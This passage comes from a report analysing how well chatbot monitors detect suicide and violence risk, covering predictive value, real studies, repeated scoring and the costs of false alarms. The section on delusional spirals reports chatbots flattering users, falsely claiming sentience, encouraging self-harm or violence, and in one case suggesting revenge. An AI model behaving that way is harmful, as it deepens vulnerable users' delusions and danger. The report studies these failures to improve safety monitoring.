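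|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death by suicide within the week | 19 | 95% | 15 | 500,000 | 0.003% |
| Death by suicide within the week | 19 | 99.9% | 15 | 10,000 | 0.15% |
| Suicidal intent now | 15,000 | 95% | 12,000 | 499,250 | 2.3% |
| Suicidal intent now | 15,000 | 99.9% | 12,000 | 9,985 | 55% |

Raising the specificity would be a great technical achievement, and it would multiply the PPV for present intent by about 23. Changing the target from death to present intent, with the specificity still at 95%, would multiply the PPV by about 760. The choice of target therefore matters at least as much as the quality of the model. For half of the alerts about death to be correct, the monitor could raise only about 15 false alarms among 10 million people. That would require a specificity of 99.99985%, far higher than any in the clinical studies.

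Even a perfect detector of suicidal intent wouldn't solve the forecasting problem. If a monitor flagged exactly the 15,000 people with suicidal intent, and all 19 people who died that week were among them, only about one in 780 of those flagged would have died. A company that treated the flag as a forecast of death would therefore be wrong about nearly all of them. The rate is close to the one in 600 among high scorers in the Stockholm emergency department.

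These sums allow each user one verdict a week. A monitor that reads every message gets many more chances to raise a false alarm.

### Choosing a target

Recognising a person's present state is a different task from forecasting their death, and it is easier to check. A counsellor can ask someone today whether they intend to kill themselves, but can check a forecast only by waiting to see what happens.

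In practice, a monitor meant to detect a person's present state usually detects certain kinds of text. OpenAI's estimate counts conversations with explicit signs of intent. A man who is planning his death but asks ChatGPT only about tax forms doesn't count as a case, so missing him doesn't lower the monitor's measured sensitivity. A monitor could therefore detect 95% of suicidal statements but a much smaller share of suicidal people.

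Anthropic chose a broader target. Its classifier is meant to detect moments when further resources could be beneficial, including fictional scenarios centred on suicide or self-harm. If a novelist writing a character's farewell letter sees the helpline banner, the classifier has worked as intended. The same alert would be a false alarm if the classifier were meant to detect only users' own intent to harm themselves.

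A broad definition like this raises the base rate and the PPV even though the software is no better. That is fine if the monitor only shows a link to a helpline. But a PPV measured against "could benefit from resources" is not evidence that flagged people intend to die.

### Attacks on other people

Predictive value is lower for planned attacks. Nobody seems to have published a base rate for chatbot users, so this example uses the same illustrative rate as before, one attack per million people a year. At that rate, ten of the 10 million users would carry out an attack in a year. The monitor with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity would flag eight of them in the week of the attack. It would also raise about 26 million false alarms that year, or more than three million for each attacker it correctly flagged. A specificity of 99.9% would still result in 65,000 false alarms for each one.

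Detecting current threats or plans, instead of predicting future violence, should raise predictive value here too, because more people threaten or plan violence than carry it out. We can't calculate by how much, since no company has published the share of users whose chats contain serious threats or plans. Such threats and plans are also harder to define, because violent language turns up in games, thrillers, history homework and complaints about a boss.

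The available counts don't fill this gap. OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline to measure them by (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). With 900 million weekly users, that is roughly one referral per 4.5 million users over three months. A monitor with 99.9% specificity would raise about 900,000 false alarms among them in one week. OpenAI's monitors must be far more specific than that, or later checks must discard almost everything they flag. A lot evidently still reaches human reviewers, since the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content.

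### The Ash study

The calculations above use invented error rates. *Beyond Simulations* reports measured rates from 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a therapy chatbot made by Slingshot AI. The researchers looked for suicidal thoughts and for self-harm without suicidal intent.

Ash has two layers of protection. The chatbot is supposed to recognise risk and offer crisis resources in its replies. Separately, a classifier reads the user's messages and displays a banner with crisis resources when it confirms a risk. The classifier first runs a fast model that flags anything possibly relevant, and then a slower LLM meant to remove false alarms.

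To find out what these layers missed, the researchers had a separate LLM judge read 20,000 randomly chosen conversations four times each, 10,000 from September 2025 and 10,000 from December. When the judge flagged a conversation and the classifier hadn't, two psychologists reviewed it, and a third settled any disagreement.

| | September | December |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's readings needed for a flag | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
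| Conversations the judge flagged | 576 | 224 |
| Of these, the classifier had flagged | 300 | 156 |
| Psychologists reviewed | 276 | 68 |
| Psychologists confirmed risk | 45 | 35 |
| Confirmed risk, but the user got no crisis resources | 3 | 0 |

The classifier missed 80 conversations in which the psychologists found a real risk. The chatbot offered crisis resources in 77 of them. The other three all involved self-harm without suicidal intent, and one depended on an ambiguous abbreviation. This is good evidence for having two layers, the classifier and the chatbot's own response. One user had invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and for how close they were to acting. The classifier didn't flag later messages written only in the code, but the chatbot interpreted them correctly and offered help.

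The classifier looks weaker when evaluated on its own. The judge and the classifier both flagged 456 conversations. Even if all of them contained a real risk, the classifier would have caught only 85% of the true cases among the conversations the judge flagged. The psychologists didn't review those 456, so the true figure may be lower. For the same reason, the study doesn't show how often users saw a banner they didn't need.

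The study's headline failure rate of 0.38% is also too low, because it divides the three failures by all 800 conversations that the judge flagged, including 264 in which the psychologists found no risk. The denominator should contain only people who needed help. Without those 264 conversations, the rate would be at least 0.56%, which is still low.

The researchers had to change their method because of false alarms. In September, one positive reading out of four was enough for a review, but only 16% of the reviewed conversations contained a risk, and the psychologists couldn't keep up. In December, under a stricter rule, they confirmed a risk in 51% of the conversations they reviewed. The stricter rule seems to have done little harm, because none of the September conversations with only one or two positive readings involved a user at risk who got no crisis resources.

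The best estimate of the judge's accuracy comes from 600 conversations, drawn at random from the full 20,000, which clinicians labelled without seeing the automated results. Six of the 600 contained a real risk, and the judge flagged all six. It also flagged five of the other 594, for a specificity of 99.2% and a PPV of 6/11, or 55%. The chatbot had offered crisis resources in all six cases that contained a real risk.

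A PPV of 55% is high for a base rate of 1%, but it comes from 11 flagged conversations, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 23% to 83%. The sensitivity could be as low as 54%. The users had also agreed to share their data for research, and people who agree to that may disclose more than others. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI.

If the same judge read conversations from a general chatbot, and 0.15% of them contained a real risk, its PPV would fall to about 15%. That assumes its sensitivity and specificity stay the same, which they may not.

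### Crisis messages in telehealth

An older, simpler system did slightly better on a much larger sample. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023) describes a monitor at Cerebral, an American online mental health care company. Its patients can message their care team about things like appointments and medication, and some also message it when they are in crisis.

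The monitor first discards every message that contains none of 275 words and phrases common in crisis messages. A simple statistical model then scores the rest by their wording. Every ten minutes, the system posts flagged messages to a work chat, where crisis specialists read them, decide what to do and mark each alert as appropriate or not. The researchers surveyed six clinicians, managers and data scientists, who were willing to tolerate many false alarms. The team decided to treat a missed crisis as 20 times worse than a false alarm.

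In October 2022, patients sent 102,471 messages, about 0.55% of which were crisis messages. The monitor caught 98% of these, with a PPV of 66%. That works out to roughly 800 alerts in the month, or fewer than 30 a day, which a small team can read. A specialist usually looked at a crisis message within 8 to 13 minutes, whereas patients had waited over nine hours on average for a response before the system existed.

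| | Ash judge, random sample | Cerebral monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | 600 conversations | 102,471 messages |
| True case | Suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Suicidal or homicidal thoughts, self-harm, domestic violence, or an ambiguous message |
| Base rate | 1.0% | 0.55% |
| Sensitivity | 100% (6 of 6) | 98% |
| Specificity | 99.2% | 99.4–99.9%, depending on the day |
| PPV | 55% | 66% |
| Who set the labels | Clinicians who couldn't see the flags | Crisis specialists responding to the flags |

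Both systems reached a usable PPV because their specificity was above 99%, far higher than that of the clinical scales. Their task was also easier because they only had to recognise distress that was already visible in the text.

Cerebral's figures probably overstate its monitor's accuracy somewhat. Ambiguous messages such as "I need help" counted as crises, so flagging one never counted as a false positive. The researchers presumed that unflagged messages were harmless unless staff later reported a crisis through the usual channels, so a crisis that both the software and the staff missed would count as a true negative. The Ash researchers avoided this problem by having clinicians read a random sample.

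At OpenAI's rate of 0.05% of messages, a monitor with Cerebral's sensitivity and a specificity of 99.7% would have a PPV of about 14%. It would also have to handle far more messages. Cerebral's specialists could read every alert and open the patient's medical record with a click.

### Why test results don't carry over

Much of the research on detecting suicide risk uses posts from crisis forums, which inflate the PPV as Areias and colleagues' synthetic test set did. On the Reddit posts that Krishnan and colleagues collected, the monitor with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity would have a PPV of 97% for the top two severity levels, compared with 2.3% for suicidal intent among weekly ChatGPT users. Krishnan and colleagues warn against using their data to project alert volumes or real-world PPV because they didn't choose the posts at random.

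Forum posts are also over-represented in broader tests of health AI. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026), a review of such benchmarks, found only 73 queries that mentioned suicidal thoughts. Of these, 62 came from forum narratives and only nine from benchmarks built around conversations with a chatbot.

Small test sets also can't measure specificity precisely enough. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) reports a test of a crisis detector on 40 Reddit posts, ten of which were not crises. The detector labelled all ten correctly, but a perfect score on ten posts is compatible with a true specificity of about 70%. It also labelled about three of the crisis posts as harmless, which the paper describes as a slight tendency towards false positives, although these errors are false negatives. Even with no false alarms, it takes about 3,000 harmless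 conversations to show with reasonable confidence that specificity is above 99.9%.

In the Cerebral study, however, the monitor's PPV was lower in testing than in use. The researchers first tested it on 481 messages, a third of which were crises, and found a specificity of only 12% and a PPV of 35%. Many of the harmless messages in that test came from patients who were within a week of a crisis, and sounded like crisis messages. In live use, most harmless messages were short and routine, and specificity rose enough to outweigh the fall in the base rate.

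The type of harmless material therefore matters as well as the base rate. A general chatbot gets many messages that nobody could mistake for a crisis, which should help specificity. It also gets song lyrics, murder mysteries and students' questions about suicide statistics, which patients rarely send to their care team. It is hard to guess which effect is larger. A company could find out by having clinicians label a random sample of its traffic, as the Ash researchers did. However, at a base rate of 0.15%, a sample of 600 conversations would contain about one true case, and finding 100 would take about 67,000.

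### The missing outcomes

Neither study tracked users' later outcomes. The Ash researchers defined success as a user at risk receiving crisis resources. Swaminathan and colleagues measured how quickly a specialist responded, and left the study of effects on hospital admissions and emergency visits to future work. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) describes predictive validity as underexplored in the detection of mental health problems by LLMs.

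Privacy is one reason. The Stockholm researchers could link each patient to the national register of deaths because the hospital knew who the patients were. The Ash researchers worked with de-identified conversations, which protects users but makes it impossible to look them up later. A chatbot company may know little more than a user's email address, and when an account stops being used, the company can't tell whether the person has died, recovered or switched to another app.

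Deaths are also too rare to study in samples of this size. If the 20,000 Ash conversations had come from 20,000 different people with the illustrative suicide rate used above, we would expect 0.04 deaths in the following week. Users of a therapy app are probably at higher risk, but even ten times that rate would give only about 0.4 expected deaths.

Suicide attempts would be a more practical outcome. According to figures cited by Swaminathan and colleagues, 1.2 million people in the United States attempted suicide in 2020 and nearly 46,000 died by suicide, a ratio of about 26 to one. At that ratio, about 260 attempts would be expected among 100,000 users who agreed to a year of follow-up, enough for a first estimate of how well a monitor's alerts predict attempts. Some of those who attempted suicide would not answer the follow-up questions, and the people who agreed to take part might differ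 from those who refused. But until a company runs a study like this, nobody can say how well any conversation monitor predicts harm.

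## Repeated scoring over a long conversation

A monitor can score a user again after every message, much as ward nurses fill in the Brøset checklist every shift. The third premise is that repeated scoring gives timely warning. This is appealing because danger may show only in a pattern of remarks. Over one evening, a user might mention that they have stopped seeing friends, that a neighbour is taking their dog for good, and that they won't need their concert tickets. Each remark has an innocent explanation, but a friend who heard all three would probably worry.

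Length can also make the chatbot less safe. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could be less reliable in long exchanges because parts of the model's safety training may degrade as the conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, but many messages later give an answer that breaks its rules. OpenAI also said the classifier it uses to block harmful content sometimes underestimated how severe the content was.

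The warning about long exchanges concerned the chatbot's replies. A separate monitor doesn't have to weaken in the same way, since its designers can have it assess each message on its own. However, it then can't detect patterns across messages.

### How quickly suicidal thinking changes

Psychologists track suicidal thinking by sending people short surveys on their phones several times a day. For six weeks, *Mapping the timescale of suicidal thinking* (Coppersmith, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) followed 105 adults who had had suicidal thoughts in the week before the study. Participants rated their desire to kill themselves and their intent to do so, each from 0 to 10. About half of the surveys they completed came hours apart, and the rest came in hour-long bursts, ten minutes apart.

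Periods of elevated suicidal thinking lasted one to three hours on average. Among people whose ratings varied often, two ratings taken less than 45 minutes apart differed 42% of the time for suicidal desire and 44% for suicidal intent. Any change counted, even a single point, so many of these shifts may have been small. A person's current intent helped predict their later intent for only two to three hours, while current desire helped predict later desire for about 20 hours.

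The results depended on how often the researchers surveyed participants. Severe desire appeared to last 9.5 hours in the widely spaced surveys, but only 1.4 hours in the ten-minute surveys. Six of the 31 people who ever reported very strong intent did so only in the ten-minute surveys. Infrequent measurement can therefore miss a peak or make it look much longer than it was. Even this study had large gaps, because the average participant answered only 39% of the surveys.

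Other studies also find that suicidal thinking fluctuates a good deal, including *Don't Miss the Moment*, a review of 23 phone-survey studies. But people also have a usual level. In *Variability and Influencing Factors of Suicidal Ideation in Adolescents*, Großmann, Lühr and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 young psychiatric inpatients seven times a day for a week. Differences between people accounted for 58% of the variation in suicidal thinking, and changes within the same person accounted for 42%. On a scale from 4 to 20, ratings jumped by more than four points between surveys 14% of the time, and by more than eight points only 2% of the time. The hospitals left out adolescents at acute risk, whose ratings might have fluctuated more.

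A single score of intent therefore goes out of date quickly. If a user says at nine in the evening that they intend to act, the score is a poor guide to their intent at one in the morning. By the time a reviewer opens the alert the next day, that state has probably passed or already led to harm. However, in the Stockholm results and the outpatient studies, a recent attempt or a past worst point remained informative for much longer. A monitor should probably keep both an estimate of the current state that fades within hours and a lasting, dated note of the worst point.

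### Whether repeated scores predict better

The most encouraging evidence for the premise comes from *A Pilot Study Using Frequent Inpatient Assessments of Suicidal Thinking* (Wang, Coppersmith and colleagues, 2021), which surveyed 83 psychiatric inpatients four to six times a day during their stay. Nine of them attempted suicide in the month after discharge, and the study compared three ways of predicting which patients would.

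| Information used | AUC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| History of suicidal thoughts and behaviour, reported at admission | 0.71 | 33% | 18% |
| Average of the repeated ratings | 0.81 | 70% | 28% |
| Pattern of the repeated ratings, including how much and how fast they changed | 0.89 | 57% | 39% |

Repeated ratings did better than a single assessment, and the most useful predictor was how often a patient's ratings jumped sharply. If this holds up, a monitor should look for sudden changes as well as high scores.

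This result may not replicate. The model that used patterns had 72 features to choose from and only nine attempts to learn from, so it could easily have picked up a pattern that exists by chance. Wang and colleagues tested the models by repeatedly splitting the same 83 patients into groups, and they call for larger studies. The PPV of 39% also depends on a base rate of 11%, which is far higher than the rate among chatbot users.

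*Digital phenotypes of real-time suicidal ideation* (Kivelä, van der Does and colleagues, 2024) found something similar in 82 adults who answered surveys four times a day for three weeks. People with intense or highly variable suicidal thoughts were more likely to attempt suicide over the next year than people whose thoughts were mild and stable. But only 36 participants had enough follow-up data, and seven of them made an attempt. The people with more variable thoughts also had more intense ones, so the study can't show that variability matters on its own.

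In the hospital study, adding the share of surveys that each patient had answered raised the AUC to 0.93 for both the averages and the patterns. Silence may therefore be informative too, but it is harder to interpret in a chat than when a patient skips a survey, because the user may have stopped typing just to do something else.

All these researchers also asked the same questions on a schedule. Chatbot users decide when to write and what about, and some may write mainly when they feel worst. A score may jump from one message to the next because the user's state has changed, or only because the topic has changed.

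### False alarms over many turns

Each time a monitor scores a conversation, it gets another chance to be wrong. If the probability of a false alarm on one turn is f, and errors on different turns are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm over n turns is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

A monitor that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless turns would flag about 18% of harmless 200-turn conversations at least once (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰), if its errors are independent from turn to turn.

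| False alarm rate per turn | 10 turns | 50 turns | 200 turns | 1,000 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 39% | 87% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 9.5% |

To keep the false-alarm rate at 0.1% for a whole 200-turn conversation, the monitor could raise only about one false alarm per 200,000 turns. A company that reports specificity per message can therefore make its monitor sound much better than it will be for heavy users.

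Real errors are rarely independent. A monitor that wrongly flags a novelist's farewell scene will probably flag the next draft too. If the same number of false alarms came in runs of about five, the share of conversations with at least one would drop from 18% to about 4%, but the people in those conversations would get several each.

Areias and colleagues published enough detail to compare the arithmetic with a real detector, although their conversations were synthetic. Their system had a specificity of 0.96 per turn. If its errors were independent, only about 56% of safe conversations would have remained unflagged after 14 turns, roughly the average length of their conversations, but 85% did. The false alarms probably clustered in the same conversations, or occurred mainly in conversations that became dangerous at another point.

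Repeated scoring also raises sensitivity. If a monitor has a 10% chance of detecting a sign on any one turn, and the sign appears on 20 turns, it has an 88% chance of detecting the sign at least once, again assuming independence. In the synthetic conversations, the detector flagged 57% of dangerous turns and 92% of dangerous conversations.

A system that eventually detects risk may still warn too late. The system's first alarm came on the same turn as the psychologists' first risk label in 55% of the risky conversations, one turn later in 14% and at least two turns later in 21%. Psychologists also often disagreed about the exact turn. When more than one flagged a conversation, their first labels were more than one turn apart in a quarter of cases. A one-turn delay may therefore reflect ambiguity about when the risk began.

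### Three ways to score a conversation

The simplest design scores each message separately and raises an alert if any score passes the threshold. It is fast, takes little compute, and can catch an explicit statement immediately. But it would not raise an alert for the messages about the dog or the concert tickets.

A monitor can instead reread the whole transcript after every message and rescore the conversation. That lets it connect remarks made hours apart and identify a farewell letter as part of a novel. The computation grows quickly, since rereading after each of 200 messages means processing 20,100 messages in total. The transcript also mixes the user's earlier states with later ones, so the monitor needs the time of each user message. Areias and colleagues, whose classifier reads all the earlier turns, found no loss of accuracy in longer conversations. However, only 47 of their 400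 test conversations had 19 or more turns, so we can't tell how well the classifier would work after 200.

The remaining design scores each message but keeps a running total. Engineers use a method called the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, to spot small, lasting changes in a process such as the output of a machine. It subtracts a fixed allowance from every score so that ordinary variation doesn't build up:

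new total = old total + score − allowance, or 0 if the result is negative

Suppose Mark, the invented patient, had spent an evening messaging a chatbot before his admission, and a monitor had scored each message for suicide risk from 0 to 10. The allowance is 3, and the monitor raises an alert when the total reaches 8. Another user makes one very dark joke in an otherwise cheerful chat.

| Message | Mark's score | Mark's total | Joker's score | Joker's total |
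|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 6 | 8 (alert) | 1 | 0 |

A monitor that flagged any single message scoring 7 or more would have missed Mark and flagged the joke. The running total avoids both errors. But if the message that scored 8 had been a sincere goodbye, the running total would have missed the most important message in the table. A cumulative score can therefore only supplement a threshold for single messages.

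Cumulative scoring is also especially vulnerable to repeated mistakes because it counts each score as new evidence, even when the monitor is making the same error each time. If the monitor mistakenly gives every page of a novel a 5, the total grows by two points per page and triggers an alert on the fourth page.

People who have lived with suicidal thoughts for years pose a related problem. If their ordinary messages score 4, the total rises by a point with each message and they trigger an alert after eight, however stable they are. The natural fix is to compare each person with their own usual level, but measuring that level requires a calm period. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that a comparable approach failed to reliably detect when a model's reasoning deteriorates over a long dialogue. The decline began at the first turn, so there was no normal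 period to use as a baseline. When the researchers applied rules developed on one model to two others, CUSUM detected 6 of 18 deteriorating dialogues in one and 1 of 18 in the other. A more sensitive rule caught 11 and 16, but it also flagged 6 and 3 of the 12 stable dialogues. A user who opens a chat because they are already desperate would also provide no calm baseline, although the study did not examine users in danger.

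The running total in the example also depends only on the messages, not on the time between them. If Mark closed the app after the fifth message and came back two days later, the total would still be 5. Because intent fades quickly, the total should also shrink as hours pass.

A sensible monitor would probably combine these designs, using a strict threshold for explicit statements and occasionally reviewing the whole transcript when the running total rises. Nobody seems to have published a test of this combination against what later happened to real chatbot users. The premise is plausible for recognising distress that builds up over a conversation, but unproven for predicting harm.

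### OpenAI's safety summaries

Some patterns extend over several conversations. A user might express suicidal intent in one chat and start another the next day with a request that looks harmless on its own. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes a feature for such cases called safety summaries. These are short, factual notes about earlier remarks that may matter in rare, high-risk situations involving suicide, self-harm or harm to others. A model trained for safety reasoning writes the notes. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time, which OpenAI doesn't specify, and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern.

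Unlike a running total, a written note can record what the user said and when, so it can distinguish an old attempt from a current plan. Mental health experts advised OpenAI on when to create a summary and how long ChatGPT should take it into account.

OpenAI tested these changes along with new training that teaches the model to use earlier context.

| Test cases | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
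|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% improvement | 16% improvement |
| Several conversations (GPT‑5.5 Instant) | 39% improvement | 52% improvement |

The percentages show how much more often the model gave the intended safe reply in conversations that OpenAI built to resemble high-risk situations. They don't measure whether the system detected real people in danger. OpenAI also doesn't report the starting rates. A 50% improvement could mean that safe replies rose from 20% to 30%, or from 60% to 90%. The remaining failure rate would be 70% in the first case and 10% in the second.

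The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy in more than 4,000 evaluations. The lower accuracy score matters because a mistake in a summary can affect later chats. If a summary recorded a novelist's plot as the novelist's own plan, ChatGPT might treat innocent questions as suspicious for as long as it kept the summary. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the summaries. This suggests that the summaries don't make everyday replies worse, but it doesn't show how often they are wrong about someone's risk.

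### Watching both parties

Clinical instruments rely on the assumption that the interviewer isn't adding to the risk. The Columbia scale has no item for what the interviewer said, because a trained nurse who spends five minutes on set questions is unlikely to make a patient suicidal. If the nurse had spent three hours agreeing with a patient that his manager had ruined his life, the patient's answers would partly reflect the nurse's behaviour. By message 200, a chatbot has had enough time to influence the user in this way.

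The clearest evidence that chatbots can do this comes from users who reported psychological harm from their chats, or whose families did. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed 391,562 messages from 19 such users, all of whose logs showed delusional thinking. An LLM labelled each message using 28 codes, such as whether the user expressed a delusion or the chatbot claimed to be sentient.

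More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, meaning they flattered the user or affirmed the user's ideas. In 21% the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it too within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. Conversations went on more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages.

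The chatbots clearly took part in the spirals, but we can't infer from these figures that their flattery caused the delusions. Keen users may have prompted the chatbot's romantic replies and would have kept talking anyway. The study also had no comparison group of people who chatted just as much without coming to harm, and 81% of the conversations were with GPT-4o, an old model.

The chatbots were also unreliable in a crisis. Two researchers confirmed 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after 56% of these messages, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm after about 10%. They discouraged violence after only 17% of the 82 messages with violent thoughts. The paper is inconsistent about how often they encouraged violence, giving the figure as a third in some places and 17% in another. In one exchange,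 a user wanted to kill employees of an AI company for supposedly killing his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested bringing her back first, and taking revenge afterwards if he still wanted to.

These logs would also be a hard test for a monitor that scores each message separately. A false alarm rate of 0.1% would produce about 390 false alarms across all messages, while only 69 messages contained suicidal or self-harm thoughts. The labelling model had a much lower false alarm rate. It flagged 81 messages as suicidal, of which the researchers confirmed 85%, and 133 as violent, of which they confirmed 62%. But it had only three earlier messages as context each time, so it couldn't have judged a change that took weeks.

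Simulations suggest that a chatbot's behaviour can get worse within a few turns. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) had an LLM play users with conditions such as depression, mania and psychosis in 810 conversations with nine chatbots. Another LLM scored every reply for how concerning it was, and the average score rose as the conversations went on. It rose most steeply when the simulated users had mania or psychosis. Some chatbots did much better than others, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed close to the lowest possible score.

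The researchers sorted the conversations into four patterns: low risk throughout, gradual escalation, early escalation, and recovery after a rise. The recovery pattern is another reason to let a running total fall after it has risen. But the conversations lasted ten turns at most, and the simulated users had instructions to provoke a failure. The study therefore shows how a chatbot can deteriorate under pressure, but it doesn't estimate how often that happens with real people.

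The result also depends on how much of the conversation the judge can read. In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues had an LLM judge replies to simulated users whose crises worsened in stages. It rated 37% of the replies as making things worse. The researchers gave the judge a description of the scenario but withheld the earlier messages so that it would assess each turn independently. Such a judge can recognise a reply that is harmful in itself, but will tend to miss one that is harmful only because the chatbot has said the same thing 50 times.

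Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, a Microsoft study from November, propose monitoring the chatbot's side over time. Their detector looks for eight behaviours in its replies:

- claiming to be conscious, to have lived a human life, to have a body or to have emotions
- asking the user to stay or return for the chatbot's own sake
- presenting itself as better than human relationships, or as a substitute for them
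- promising to agree with the user whatever happens
- encouraging the user to violate someone else's privacy.

A light classifier picks out suspicious replies and an LLM checks them. On human-labelled replies, the combination averaged a PPV of 86% and a sensitivity of 76%. It flagged 1.5% of replies in a broad sample of ordinary chats and 14.9% in a set of conversations from the same group of users that Moore and colleagues studied. One would hope for a higher rate in the second set, but the two sets also differ in many other ways.

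In the conversations from the delusion study, after the detector found a behaviour in one reply, it was 3.6 to 7.3 times as likely as usual to find the same behaviour in the next, depending on the behaviour. This is direct evidence that turns in a long chat aren't independent. This clustering may mean that one such reply leads to another, or just that some conversations contain far more such replies throughout.

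A flag from Akpinar and colleagues' detector means that the chatbot behaved in a way that could plausibly contribute to harm. It is not evidence that a user has come to harm, and they say nobody should use it to judge an individual user. They have not shown that any pattern of flags predicts harm. None of the eight behaviours directly concerns suicide or violence, so the detector couldn't replace a monitor that reads what the user writes.

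Monitoring both the user and the chatbot would still help a company choose the right response. If the user's messages grow darker while the chatbot's replies remain sound, the user may need more help than a chatbot can give. If the chatbot has begun to claim that it loves the user and that nobody else understands them, the company should correct the chatbot as well, for example by moving the conversation to a new session with a short safety note. The company can do this without predicting what the user will do next or telling anyone else about the conversation.

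## The costs of false alarms and missed cases

The fourth premise is that the responses to alarms help people more than the alarms hurt them. This depends on the response, so it can be true when a monitor triggers a helpline banner and false when the same monitor triggers a police visit.

### A threshold for each response

Let p be the probability that a flagged user is a true case. For a large batch of alerts, this is the PPV. Let C be the harm that a response does to someone who didn't need it, and B its net benefit to someone who did, after subtracting any harm it does to that person. Responding is better than doing nothing if the expected gain is larger than the expected loss:

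p × B > (1 − p) × C

which is the same as

p > C / (C + B)

If a needed response does as much good as a needless one does harm, the threshold for responding is a 50% chance that the response is needed. If a needed response does 20 times as much good, the threshold falls to 1/21, or about 4.8%. The telehealth company Cerebral used roughly this trade-off when it counted a missed crisis as 20 times worse than a false alarm.

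The table applies the rule to five responses. The values of C and B are invented, and their unit is the harm of one needlessly gentle reply. A true case here is a person who has suicidal intent now. The last two columns give the total benefit minus the total harm from 1,000 alerts, first at a PPV of 7.5%, as in the report's opening example, and then at 55%, the judge's PPV in the Ash study.

| Response | C | B | Threshold | Net effect at 7.5% | Net effect at 55% |
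|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentler reply | 1 | 200 | 0.5% | +14,075 | +109,550 |
| Hotline notice | 2 | 300 | 0.7% | +20,650 | +164,100 |
| Human review | 10 | 500 | 2.0% | +28,250 | +270,500 |
| Call to a relative | 200 | 800 | 20% | −125,000 | +350,000 |
| Police visit | 1,500 | 1,000 | 60% | −1,312,500 | −125,000 |

At a PPV of 7.5%, the first three responses are worthwhile and the last two do more harm than good. Readers may well disagree with these values. Someone who thinks police visits save far more lives might multiply their benefit by ten, which would lower the threshold to 13%. A PPV of 7.5% would still be too low, but 55% would be more than enough.

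The rule compares each response with doing nothing, so it justifies drastic responses at too low a probability. A company whose staff already read flagged chats should compare a phone call to a relative with that review alone. In the table, the call adds 300 units of benefit and 190 of harm, so it is better than review alone only if p is above 190/490, or 39%. By the same reasoning, a police visit is better than a call only if p is above 87%.

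Human review can also change p. If a reviewer's judgement that a case is real multiplied the odds by ten, a probability of 7.5% would rise to about 45%, high enough to justify the call but not the police. A factor of ten is optimistic, because the reviewer reads the same text as the software and may make the same mistake about a novelist's farewell letter. Asking the user brings in new information. The school chatbot in *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth* tells a student that it is concerned about serious harm and asks whether it got that right. If the student says no, a clinician checks the chat within 24 hours. If the student confirms a severe problem, the chatbot takes them through a severity measure, such as the Columbia scale, and a safety plan, and the system notifies school staff.

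### How accurate prediction must be to pay

Ross, Zuromski and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients*, estimated accuracy thresholds for two real treatments. They modelled American adults who have a primary care doctor. A prediction model flags some of these patients as being at risk of suicide. Each flagged patient has an extra appointment costing $76, and the doctor then offers either a safety plan with follow-up phone calls or cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT). The researchers counted prediction as cost-effective if it cost the health system at most $150,000 for each year of healthy life gained.

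| | Safety plan and calls | CBT |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per patient | $96 | $1,088 |
| Reduction in suicide attempts | 17% | 53% |
| Sensitivity needed at 95% specificity | 17% | 36% |
| PPV needed for attempts | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| PPV needed for deaths | 0.07% | 0.15% |

So the phone calls could be worth paying for even if more than 99% of flagged patients would not have attempted suicide that year. Ross and colleagues point out that doctors accept similar odds in other areas of medicine. US guidelines, for example, recommend offering blood thinners to patients with an irregular heartbeat once their annual risk of stroke exceeds 0.6% to 2%. *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* summarises another economic study, which found that a prediction tool for people with severe mental illness in England could save money when a 1% risk triggered extra care.

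This is a good argument that prediction can be useful despite a low PPV, possibly even for chatbot companies. A model as good as those that Spittal and colleagues reviewed would have a PPV of about 0.1% for suicide within a year in the general population, which is high enough to justify the calls but not CBT. However, no conversation monitor has been shown to predict suicide deaths that well. Flagging 5% of 10 million users just once, and giving each of them the appointment and the calls, would also cost about $86 million.

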